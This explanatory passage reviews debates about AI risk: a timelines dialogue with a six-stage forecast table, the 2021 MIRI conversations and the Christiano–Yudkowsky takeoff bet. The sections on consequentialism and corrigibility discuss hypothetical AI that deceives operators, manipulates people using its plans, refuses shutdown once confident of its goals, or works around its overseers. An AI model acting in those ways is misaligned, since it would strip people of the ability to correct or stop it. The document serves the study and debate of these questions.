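Habryka suggested another explanation. For a few years companies could train much larger systems by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for the chip industry to grow. Two people who disagree modestly about how much computing power AI needs can therefore disagree by many years about when it will arrive, if one expects it before the fast growth ends and the other thinks it needs slightly more computing power than that growth will provide. Cotra thought training runs would cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace the remote workers by then. Kokotajlo accepted that they disagreed about this but said the underlying cruxes were the ones they had already discussed.

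They also differed over how to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's forecast left little room for it. Kokotajlo said the law applies when someone imagines a series of steps and assumes they will go smoothly. He said it doesn't apply to extending a trend, since nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halves the slope to allow for bad planning. He could easily imagine powerful AI in 2025, so he had doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. Erdil thought people should normally multiply their estimates, and that adding a few years wasn't enough.

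### What separated Erdil from both

Erdil thought the computing-power model was pretty good, and if he had trusted it completely, he would have agreed with Cotra about the jobs. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think it had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he expected the long wait that is normal for technologies nobody has a plan for, because he saw no other clear route to such AI.

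Cotra objected that the model covered a very broad range of possibilities, and that almost everyone who had forecast AI with any success had started from computing power. Erdil said he could easily be missing something. He had once thought one of the upper limits in Cotra's report was solid, and only later noticed that it needed a correction. The correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that when he trusted the limit.

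Cotra and Erdil then found a more concrete subject, the ability to apply knowledge to new situations. People can learn things very far from anything evolution prepared them for, such as how to run a company, but AI systems were much worse at this. Cotra asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained on platform games, puzzle adventures and visual novels that became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of practice. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards Cotra's view, and it would have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's.

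This doesn't meet CFAR's definition of a double crux, despite the resemblance, because Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would get this good at transfer in the next few years. They disagreed about what would follow if it didn't. Erdil thought that poor transfer would keep AI from replacing people in most jobs. Cotra thought developers could train AI directly to do AI research, much as evolution gave grizzly bears an instinct for catching salmon, and that such an AI could speed up progress without being good at everything. Kokotajlo agreed with her bear analogy but expected fewer awkward gaps in AI's abilities, so he didn't consider transfer a crux.

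The three had therefore narrowed their disagreement to whether an AI that was excellent at research but poor at learning unfamiliar skills would greatly speed up AI progress, and all of them approved a summary to roughly that effect. This is a better question than "how long will it take?", and they would have had trouble arriving at it by writing three separate posts.

### A story in six stages

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a short story about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) arriving very soon. He asked the others how their probability of AGI by 2027 would change if each part of the story came true.

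| Stage of the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a version of it becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat it as a colleague, and it doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
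| Early 2026: it does nearly all the AI research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The numbers are easier to compare as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Between the start and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds grow by a factor of 9, from 1 to 9, Cotra's by a factor of 12, and Erdil's by a factor of about 7. All three would therefore treat two years of rapid progress as roughly equally strong evidence. Most of the difference between Kokotajlo's 90% and Erdil's 30% existed before the story began, which suggests that they differ mainly in their priors.

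At the next stage, when the AI takes over research, the odds roughly double for Kokotajlo and Cotra, but Erdil's grow about 44 times, as his probability goes from 30% to 95%. The others were surprised that someone whose median was 40 years away would become so sure. Erdil explained that he had taken "basically doing all the work by itself" to mean that the AI could run the whole company. If it could only do the research, his probability might rise only slightly from 30%, or not at all. His 95% depended on how he read that phrase, which came out only because the others were there to ask.

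One participant warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the exercise was still worthwhile, and he was right that it revealed something. Because the last stage lets readers use whichever definition of AGI they like, the predictions about these stages aren't registered forecasts, though the ones about remote jobs come closer to being so.

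### What changed their minds afterwards

None of the three reported a new median during the conversation. About a year later, a reader asked whether their views had changed, and all three answered in the comments.

| | Median in November 2023, for 99% of remote jobs | What they said about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | Still 2027, for AGI |
| Cotra | 13 years | Substantially shorter, and close to the reader's, which was about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's |
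| Erdil | 40 years | 30 years, for the complete automation of remote jobs |

The forecasts don't all cover the same event. Replacing every remote job is harder than replacing 99% of them, so Erdil moved at least as far as the difference in the numbers. By "halfway" the reader meant the geometric mean, which for 4 and 13 years is about 7 and would put Cotra's median at around 2031. All three answers date from around the start of 2025, too long ago to show what any of them thinks now.

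Cotra changed her view because of test results. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests in which AI systems attempt tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to do nearly all of them by 2026, but a year later systems seemed on course to do so in early 2025, about twice as fast as she had guessed. Erdil mentioned revenue in particular. In the dialogue he had imagined AI companies each earning $30 billion a year after ten years, and the reader pointed out that OpenAI was on course to reach that in three.

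Cotra's answer led to another useful exchange with Kokotajlo. She had expected AI assistants that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI that could do an hour of programming, but the programming AI came first. If the assistants had arrived too, she said, her forecast would have been the same as his. They disagreed about whether powerful AI has to become useful to ordinary people first. Cotra thought that many people strongly believe it does, that Kokotajlo hardly believed it, and that she was somewhere in between. Kokotajlo called this reasonable and said he expected widely useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. They found a clearer crux in a few comments than in three hours of dialogue, probably because they now had a year of evidence to interpret.

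People outside the dialogue could check details there too. One commenter doubted Cotra's claim that AI could already do programming tasks that take experts several hours. Nearly every system failed almost all the tasks that took people more than 40 minutes on one of the tests she had cited, a set of computer-security challenges. Someone answered that those times came from the fastest professional teams and that an ordinary expert would need much longer. Others argued about how much longer but didn't settle it.

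The reader who asked for the updates thought most of the considerations in the dialogue were still important a year later. Another reader called most of the dialogue wasted effort because it relied on general analogies instead of discussing how the first AGI would work.

Kokotajlo and others later ran versions of the story exercise several times. Participants found it valuable but said the discussion helped less than having to write out the future they thought most likely, so later versions mostly dropped the discussion. The reader thought that trying out this approach might be the most important effect of the dialogue, but doubted that anyone had changed their mind much. *AI 2027* is a much longer story of the same kind. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that more detail makes any such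 story less likely to come true, but gives people specific claims to examine.

Kokotajlo needed to say what his six-stage story was for. A reader couldn't tell whether it was a prediction or an unusually fast case, and concluded that Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 looked somewhat too aggressive. Kokotajlo replied that the story was only a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median, and apologized for not making that clear.

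### How dialogues fail

Many dialogues never begin because nobody finds a partner. Habryka's offer was open only to people whose work he already knew. This was a sensible way to protect his time, but a critic he didn't know would still have to write a post first, even with a good objection.

People may also find a partner who already agrees with them. Habryka had offered to discuss the basic case for AI risk as well as Pope's critiques, and the person who accepted the former seemed to share his view of recent results. This person was open to talking to others but preferred a partner with a fairly similar outlook. Such a conversation is more comfortable and probably easier to follow, but two people who share a view can't tell each other what an opponent's cruxes are, and the disagreement with Pope remains unchanged.

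A partner can also stop replying. An abandoned draft leaves readers with nothing, so it is safer to publish after a few exchanges. Questions can also go unanswered while everyone is still writing. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had forecast AI from the growth of computing power, was "looking super good". Erdil understood that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it happened in 2037, near Cotra's median, the wait would have been more than twice as long as Moravec expected. Erdil admitted that he hadn't read Moravec's book and asked her to explain. The conversation had moved on to whether GPT-4 could play tic-tac-toe, and nobody returned to Moravec's forecast. A moderator can prevent this by keeping a list of open questions.

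The participants can also drift away from the question they came to discuss. When Habryka asked Erdil which of his beliefs the others would reject, Erdil named his scepticism about arguments with wild conclusions, and said it mattered most for the energy forecast. Kokotajlo thought this heuristic was a poor guide to the truth and didn't know how to make progress on it, so he suggested discussing jobs first. Erdil agreed and called his defence of the heuristic a "tangent". They had a good reason to choose the easier question, but they never returned to the harder one. The post opens with a graph of their energy forecasts, and Erdil's remark about his scepticism is almost the only explanation of why the curves are so far apart.

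## Moderating a long debate and publishing the transcript: the 2021 MIRI conversations

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky and several of his critics argued in private chat channels, with a moderator, to try to find out why they disagreed about AI. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022. Its summary page lists twelve logs in the main series, plus two essays that are part of the same argument. One reader reported a total LessWrong word count of 198,846, or about 13 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

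### How the debates worked

MIRI set up channels on Discord, a chat service, and Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, moderated. In the first log, which covers 5 to 12 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued for 90 minutes, took a break of about half an hour and argued for another 90 minutes. Soares kept time and otherwise said little. Spectators could post suggestions during the break.

Between sessions, Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document and Yudkowsky commented on the wording. Soares wrote longer notes on points he thought hadn't come across. The published log includes all of this, so readers can see which misunderstandings the participants noticed and how they dealt with them.

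Rob Bensinger of MIRI did most of the work of turning the logs into posts. He and his helpers fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, and reordered some messages that had crossed so that answers followed questions. They removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited, but nothing else of substance. After the last log, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Ngo, Soares and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, took questions from readers on LessWrong.

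The transcript was only lightly edited, but the participants held back some of what they thought. Yudkowsky wouldn't describe the plan he actually had in mind for preventing catastrophe, or speculate about how someone might build AGI. He was also reluctant to say anything they might have to delete, because the rest of the log would make less sense without it. Ngo avoided the politics of AI partly because it was a more sensitive subject to discuss in public. Soares said he would happily cut sensitive passages if that helped Yudkowsky and Ngo converge.

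### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky began by saying that, even if things go well at first, he expects the period when very few organizations have AGI to last only three months to two years. After that, he expects so many to have it that someone will make a version powerful enough to destroy the world. To prevent this, in his view, one of the first organizations has to use its own AI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act.

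His example was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he wouldn't really do this and chose it only to show how much power a pivotal act needs. Such an act has to be something people can't do without superhuman AI, because otherwise they could do it now.

The term "pivotal act" also covers less violent plans. In the question session, someone proposed finding a cheap way to align AI, getting everyone to use it and relying on regulation to catch the rest. They expected Yudkowsky to call this a pivotal act too, but to say that nobody would find such a method in time. So people can reject his talk of pivotal acts and still have the same disagreement with him about how hard alignment is.

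### Why Yudkowsky thinks a useful AI is a dangerous one

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that only results make an action right or wrong. Yudkowsky uses the word for a way of choosing actions. A system is consequentialist in his sense if it searches through possible actions, predicts where they lead and picks the ones whose outcomes score highest. His argument has four steps:

1. A pivotal act needs a plan that works in a complicated world, where most plans fail.
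2. Finding such a plan takes a powerful search through actions and their consequences.
3. Training that produces a search this powerful will also make it good at things nobody trained it for.
4. So, by default, the first AI that can perform a pivotal act can also find ways around the people in charge of it.

Yudkowsky explained the third step with cars. In his logged conversation with Ngo, he said that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He thinks that designing nanotechnology and outwitting people are similar in the same way, although hardly anyone sees how.

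He also wanted Ngo to stop thinking about the AI's motives. His example was a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind and wants nothing, but it would still deceive the people near it if that led to more paperclips.

In his notes, Soares connected this with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. He compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target, refocusing when there is fog and changing direction when there is a mirror in the way. In this analogy, people who shut the AI down are more fog, and people who try to change its goals are more mirrors. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create themselves, which is a strange thing to ask for. Yudkowsky called the analogy a good one.

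He and Soares think the fault is hard to avoid because a plan succeeds only if its parts don't undo each other. Suppose someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple and gained nothing. Training that removes this kind of waste makes all of a system's actions push in one direction. But the mathematics doesn't determine the direction, so a very capable AI could be pushing towards something terrible.

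### What Ngo doubted

Ngo agreed that a sufficiently powerful search would be dangerous, but he doubted that the first very useful systems would need one. He suggested alignment research as the pivotal act, and he thought AI could become far better than people at research before it became far better at gaining power. Evolution selected people for surviving and competing with each other and hardly at all for doing science, so an AI trained on science might not have the same mix of abilities.

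For example, developers might train an AI on experiments that last a few hours or days. The AI might understand the results better than any human scientist but forget what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded a long memory. Ngo thought GPT-3, then a leading language model, already reasoned fairly well without pursuing goals of its own.

Yudkowsky accepted more of this than his conclusion suggests. He thought that if proving one difficult theorem would save the world, an AI might be able to prove it by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns, without becoming dangerous. He also agreed that an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider would be safer than one that planned experiments. But he couldn't think of a way to save the world with either AI.

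Ngo then asked about an AI that writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would be only slightly safer, since a plan that nobody fully understands can be deadly no matter who carries it out. Ngo wondered whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would use its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designing nanotechnology spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, they would die.

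They came closest to a concrete test late in the second session. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differed from predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky said that if the two problems weren't different in kind, people could perhaps build nanotechnology safely with an AlphaFold 3. He didn't believe this, but he marked the question as a possible crux just as Ngo suggested moving on. A reader returned to it in the question session months later, describing an AI trained only to approximate quantum mechanics that engineers could use to arrange atoms and improve a tiny motor.

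Soares suggested a broader crux in his notes of 12 September. He and Yudkowsky thought that systems built from "zillions of shallow patterns" would be too weak either to save the world or to destroy it. Soares suspected that Ngo thought they could save it, and asked Ngo to correct him. Whether such systems could save the world is a much narrower question than whether alignment is hard. According to MIRI's summary, Ngo and Yudkowsky were still discussing it when they finished on 4 October.

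### The quick question

On 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing Ngo's suspicion that Yudkowsky trusted big abstractions too much. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasized AI that improves itself, but AI then advanced quickly without improving itself. Ngo thought the abstraction of consequentialism might mislead Yudkowsky in a similar way. Yudkowsky admitted he had overlooked a more boring route to powerful AI, but said his arguments had been about what happens once AI is very capable, and that nothing had refuted them.

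They then discovered that they had understood the word "miracle" differently. Yudkowsky had said that people should be ready to take advantage of one, and Ngo had taken the word to mean an event with a negligible probability. Yudkowsky said such events were no use in planning. He put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to make use of one. Ngo had revised his understanding of Yudkowsky's position, though not his views on AI, and said he was now "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI would think.

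After a break, Ngo asked about expected utility theory, which underlies much of what Yudkowsky means by consequentialism. According to the theory, a consistent agent acts as if it multiplied the value of each possible outcome by its probability, added up the results for each action and chose the action with the highest total. Ngo asked whether the theory's successful predictions in economics were important evidence for it, and said a quick response would be fine.

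Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence, because evolution had shaped people to run around the savannah, yet they had gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky said the theory made some, but they were so basic that everyone already believed them. His examples were that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them making money one way, they look for another.

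Ngo objected that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that deep theories usually also predict something new. Yudkowsky answered that there were only two good examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings, so anyone thinking about AGI had to reason from what people had already seen. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions more worrying.

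Forty-seven minutes after Ngo's question, Soares said Ngo and Yudkowsky seemed to be going in a circle. He proposed that they take a short break and then paraphrase each other until both were satisfied. Yudkowsky said he would find this harder than usual because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out. Ngo was willing to try it or to change the subject, since he had only wanted a quick clarification, and they moved on to another topic.

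Ngo was reasonable to ask Yudkowsky for a prediction. Yudkowsky is right that a theory can be true without having predicted anything new, but he was asking Ngo to accept a confident forecast about machines that nobody had built, based on an abstraction that he said he didn't know how to teach. Christiano also asked for a prediction when he replied to "AGI Ruin" the following year.

Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the debate in the comments after MIRI published the log. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating a tool for organizing knowledge as if it were a theory like Newton's, and that it would be a mistake to demand proof that calculus was fit for predicting the planets' motions. Ngo explained his position better in his reply than he had in the debate. He agreed to stop using the word "powerful", and said he wanted predictions because they help distinguish a precise idea from an evocative metaphor.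 He compared Yudkowsky's concept with George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he thought was too loosely defined to yield reliable predictions.

The rest of the session was about governments. Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was that they would do nothing to prepare before a disaster, though he wasn't sure its probability was above 50%. Ngo pointed out that many countries had made enormous sacrifices to reduce a risk during the COVID pandemic, and might do so again. Yudkowsky called this reasoning absurdly optimistic and said it wasn't sane. Soares warned him about making personal attacks, and Ngo explained that he was showing that Yudkowsky had chosen only pessimistic examples, not predicting that governments would respond as they had to COVID. By then Ngo had said that the format was reaching diminishing returns.

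### Shah asks them to check his summary

Rohin Shah also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarized research for people in the field. On 6 November he sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate and asked whether he had misrepresented them. Shah and Yudkowsky's log, the last in the series, includes the draft and the replies:

| Shah's draft | The objection | What Shah or the objector proposed |
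|---|---|---|
| This was Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky had adapted his answers to Ngo's questions | Call it his argument in this particular dialogue |
| Catastrophe follows unless people find a way to constrain the AI's goals | Yudkowsky didn't want to rule out other solutions | Say that people should expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Yudkowsky finds it plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI could do alignment research safely | Yudkowsky said it wasn't plausible at all | Say that any AI that helped enough to matter would almost certainly be dangerous already |
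| Ngo was talking about "narrow AI" | Ngo also meant fairly general systems, such as one that only answers questions | Describe them as less general or less agentic than a system that could destroy the world |
| People would use narrow AI to save the world but not to destroy it | Ngo thought that plenty of people would use it destructively | None, but Ngo rejected the claim |

Shah wrote "plausible" because Yudkowsky, in the first log, had called a similar idea one of the "more plausible" miracles. Yudkowsky apparently meant that it was more likely than other miracles, but Shah had taken him to mean that it was fairly likely. Ngo's wording had caused a similar misunderstanding in September, when he wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough" and Yudkowsky objected that this meant giving up. They needed two days of comments to agree on adding "on our current trajectory".

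Shah agreed to stop writing "main argument", but asked what role the argument did play. It might be one of several independent reasons to expect doom, in which case refuting it would make almost no difference, or it might be the central case, worded for Ngo. Any critic would need to know which before spending weeks on a refutation. The published emails don't include an answer.

### What would a helpful AI do?

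In the draft, Shah also wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do alignment research, because it looked like a major crux. Yudkowsky responded by asking him what, concretely, such an AI would do. He suspected that optimists kept their plans vague so that they could imagine a powerful AI when asked whether it would be useful and a weak one when asked whether it would be safe.

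Shah gave three examples. One AI could label the parts of another AI's network in terms people understand. It could rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that would make the other AI behave badly, so that developers could train that behavior away.

Yudkowsky said that he had always expected researchers to try things like this. He said he could come up with 60 such ideas, and that three would work at the usual success rate of 5%. But he thought they would only give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, with no way to stop it. Shah said his third example involved changing the AI, though he expected Yudkowsky to dismiss it as a trick. Shah concluded that he had been wrong about the crux, since they now agreed on what a helpful AI would do but still disagreed about whether it would be enough.

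The next day Shah said the crux seemed to be how difficult alignment is. Soares said he would find this more believable if Shah could first describe the other problems that worried Yudkowsky, in terms Yudkowsky accepted, and explain why more transparent AI wouldn't solve them.

### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Shah then asked why developers couldn't train an AI to do what people consider right in easy, safe situations and hope it would behave equally well in dangerous ones. He wasn't sure this would work, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to fail. Yudkowsky saw one, because he expected the AI's skill at planning to carry over to the new situations but not its willingness to accept correction.

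Shah offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample. A CIRL system starts out uncertain about what people want and learns by watching them and asking questions. While uncertain, it avoids doing anything irreversible. Shah thought this made it corrigible in a sense.

Yudkowsky replied that the system accepts correction only while it has something to learn, and that once it is confident, it won't let anyone switch it off. That is fine if it has learned the right goal, but disastrous if its designers made a mistake at the beginning. Soares said, and Yudkowsky agreed, that corrigibility is for surviving a failure to "do the job right on the first try".

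Shah realized that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean an AI's ability to find out what its goals should be, so that nobody had to specify them in advance. His former colleagues at a Berkeley research centre had distinguished MIRI's meaning of the word from Christiano's, and he had mixed the two up late at night. Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept, said Shah's meaning was "absolutely not" what he had intended.

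By morning Shah had changed his mind about the history. He now thought MIRI and Christiano had always meant much the same behaviour but wanted it for different reasons, either to survive mistakes or to help an AI learn good goals. He said this distinction was new to him and thanked the others for it. He also agreed that CIRL wouldn't help anyone survive a failure, though he still thought it showed that a powerful planner could be cautious and ask useful questions.

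Ngo doubted even that, because an AI playing a computer game also sends out scouts and acts cautiously while it is unsure how to win, so these habits don't show that a system is aiming at anything good. Shah answered that he was claiming only that caution and effective planning were compatible. He said he didn't know how to give the AI the right starting assumptions.

The larger disagreement remained. Later in the same log, Yudkowsky said that any consistent story about how an AI works would lead to a less optimistic forecast than a list of properties someone would like it to have. Shah replied that he didn't understand why this was true of every such story.

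### A reply post inside the series

Alongside the live debates, the series included a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, in which he wrote his opponents' lines as well as his own. It mainly criticized Cotra's report, which based its forecast on "biological anchors", comparisons with living things such as the human brain. Yudkowsky argued that such methods are useless for predicting when AGI will arrive.

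Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied with a post in December. MIRI's summary lists three of his points: Hans Moravec's old forecasts, which Yudkowsky had used as a warning, looked good in hindsight; the report didn't assume that AGI would come from today's methods; and Karnofsky saw its estimate as a soft upper limit, not a prediction of the most likely date.

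The last point matters most. Suppose the report shows that by a certain year someone could afford to build AGI by a wasteful method. If a critic objects that developers will find a cleverer method, Karnofsky can agree, because AGI would then arrive earlier and that year would still be an upper limit. To refute him, the critic must argue that even the wasteful method would fail or would cost much more. A real opponent could have told Yudkowsky this during the dialogue, but his imaginary one could make only the objections he had thought of.

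MIRI's page lists no further post by Yudkowsky on the subject. The question about Moravec was still open two years later, in *AI Timelines*.

### What each thread achieved

| Thread | Outcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on pivotal acts | Narrowing | They moved from whether alignment is hard to whether shallow systems can do enough |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on the evidence for expected utility theory | Restatement | Ngo later explained his request better |
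| Ngo and Yudkowsky on governments | Restatement | Neither accepted the other's examples |
| Shah's draft summary | Correction | Shah accepted that "main argument" was wrong and published a revised version |
| Shah and Yudkowsky on AI that helps with alignment | Narrowing | Shah dropped what he had thought was a major crux |
| Shah and Yudkowsky on corrigibility | Concession | Shah changed his view of what the word meant and what CIRL could do |
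| Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on biological anchors | Restatement | Karnofsky explained what the estimate was for |

Christiano and Yudkowsky's long argument about takeoff, which takes up much of the series, led to forecasts and a bet.

Most of the concessions were about what someone had meant. This is useful, because people who misunderstand each other can't find a crux, but it is a modest result for weeks of argument. Yudkowsky conceded the least. He admitted a mistake about 2008 but presented it as a lesson he had already learned, and none of the exchanges above changed his view of how hard alignment is.

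A reader of the first log changed their mind about a more substantial question. They had asked in the comments why an AI should learn competence more easily than good values, since both seem equally complicated. Someone replied that almost any demanding goal rewards competence, but very few reward good values. The reader thought about people who become corrupt when they gain power, found no clear counterexamples and said they were "updating toward your view". The argument was close to one of Yudkowsky's, but it was short and answered the reader's question.

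### What the participants thought of it

Yudkowsky reread the first log in November and wrote a note for the start of it. He had come with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck and had tried to address those points first, while Ngo had come with questions. Yudkowsky noticed that this made him look evasive, and thought it would have looked better if both of them had begun by stating their positions or if he had just answered Ngo's questions.

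Ngo later decided that he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to abstractions and had trouble even describing the difference. He thought more debate would probably run into the same problem. He suggested that people instead try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive his conclusions themselves, and then explain them in new ways that might lead to clearer cruxes. This would be a lot of work to do for an opponent, but it could help people who suspect Yudkowsky is right and can't follow his explanations.

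In the question session, someone suggested that Yudkowsky describes the future he expects while his critics list possibilities that aren't absurd. Christiano didn't recognize himself in this. He said he had a full picture of the future, made up of many possible worlds with different probabilities. He was somewhat sceptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking and felt Yudkowsky oversold it, but he thought their different communication styles, including different standards for how people should argue, probably mattered more.

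A later review on LessWrong called the first log perhaps the best of the series. The reviewer agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares and thought their arguments were important, but found them "kind of closed off". If the arguments are right, much of what people call alignment research stops seeming useful, and researchers lose most of their common ground about what to do next. Many people's jobs and funding also depend on the arguments being wrong. The reviewer thought this might be why the field couldn't keep track of the arguments, even though many of its members found them convincing.

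### How the arguments reached readers

Few people will read 13 hours of chat, so most will depend on a summary. Yudkowsky expected this and asked readers not to call anything his "main" idea or the "key point". The log of his conversation with Ngo opens with his list of replacements, such as "Eliezer replied that" for "Eliezer's main reply is". He wanted people to report what he had said instead of guessing how much it mattered to him. The request is fair, but readers who need to know which claims support his conclusion will still have to guess unless he tells them.

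MIRI's page summarises each log in a few sentences. The summary of the first log covers pivotal acts, Yudkowsky's argument and Soares's laser, but not Ngo's objection. The summary of the next log has one sentence about Ngo's scepticism. Someone who reads only these two summaries will learn why Yudkowsky is worried but hardly anything about why Ngo is less worried.

Shah's newsletter is a better place to start. His draft, which both debaters checked, set out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps, followed by Ngo's responses and Yudkowsky's answers, and kept Shah's own opinion separate. Scott Alexander reviewed the Ngo debate, the biological anchors exchange and the takeoff argument in separate posts on his blog, which reached people who would not have read the chat logs. One listener found the audio versions easy to follow even though a single voice read every part.

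Bensinger said in the question session that he didn't plan to write a full summary. He preferred that people study one part in depth and say what they learned and where they disagreed. Some readers clearly needed a summary, though. One had followed the series closely enough to quote from the final log but was "still very vague" about how Yudkowsky had answered Ngo.

### What the moderator could have done differently

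Soares could have asked Ngo and Yudkowsky to write a page each before they started, as Yudkowsky suggested afterwards. He could also have insisted on direct answers. Early in the first session, Ngo asked whether a claim was a crux for Yudkowsky and got two long paragraphs. A reader complained that Yudkowsky could have said yes or no. With a yes or no as well as the paragraphs, Ngo would have known whether to continue with that question.

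Ngo wrote the summaries of both sides, so Yudkowsky corrected Ngo's understanding of him far more often than Ngo could check Yudkowsky's. On the first day, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could summarize Ngo's position without turning it into a straw man. Soares twice proposed that Yudkowsky try to paraphrase Ngo, and both times the debate continued without a paraphrase. Soares could have delayed the next topic until Yudkowsky had produced one that Ngo accepted.

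Soares could also have kept Yudkowsky and Ngo on the most promising questions for longer. When Yudkowsky marked the comparison with AlphaFold as a possible crux, Soares could have given it the next half hour. Yudkowsky had said he disagreed with many optimists about whether weaker AI could save the world, but Ngo kept putting this question aside because he knew less about geopolitics. Ngo pointed out that someone else might have much more to say about it, and Soares could have invited that person for one session.

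Yudkowsky often said that people could understand consequentialism only by doing exercises, and that he didn't know which ones to give them. But he did mention one from MIRI's workshops, which was to design an AI that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to make them do so. According to him, a roomful of people spent several days on this and every design failed. Ngo could have proposed a design and let Yudkowsky attack it. That would have given them a specific case to argue about, and Ngo could have judged for himself whether the failures had a common cause.

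A second moderator closer to Ngo's view would also have helped. Soares was fair, and he sometimes stated Ngo's objections more clearly. But he agreed with Yudkowsky, and in his notes he mostly tried to explain Yudkowsky's arguments again. Ngo had nobody to do this for him, and because of the time difference he was arguing until half past eleven at night. Near the end of the second session, he apologized for a confusing question and said he was getting tired.

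## Turning a disagreement into forecasts and bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff began in the same chat channels as Ngo's debate and continued in the comments after MIRI published the logs. Unlike Ngo and Yudkowsky, they found an event that would either happen or not within a few years, and to which they gave different probabilities. They bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils have two days to solve six hard problems. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

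### Setting up a bet

Nadia and Tom, who disagree about whether her monitor will still work next year, could set up a bet in four steps:

1. Find an event to which they give different probabilities, and whose outcome they will see soon enough to use. Theirs is whether the monitor passes the 85% test next year.
2. Fix the terms. They have to agree on how many faults to test, what counts as a catch after the trouble with the crashes, and who decides if a result is unclear.
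3. Record both probabilities, with the date. Each should write a number down before hearing the other's, or they may drift together and lose the difference they wanted to test.
4. Say in advance how each result would change their minds. If the monitor passed, Tom would admit that he had misjudged coding systems. But the test isn't a crux for him, so he should also say that his advice to companies would stay the same.

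The third step is unreliable when done from memory. Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of sudden progress. He recalled that skilled forecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader was able to check this because two forecasting sites had stored their forecasts, and both had put the chance at about 65% just before the match. Others pointed out that AlphaGo's earlier win over the European champion had surprised people, so Yudkowsky may have remembered a real surprise but misdated it.

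### Smooth takeoff and sudden takeoff

Christiano had set out his view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

He reasons that before anyone has an extremely capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already be so valuable that companies would build and sell it first. By then they would be spending so much on AI that nobody could get far ahead with one cheap trick. AI should therefore take over AI research when it is about as fast at research as people are, and the pace of research should change little at the handover.

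Even "gradual" progress could be fast. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would take a year in total.

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano directly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will come first but denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of our impact. Regulations may also keep weaker AI from doing much for the economy. He said that even if AI could build houses cheaply, the law would still forbid building them.

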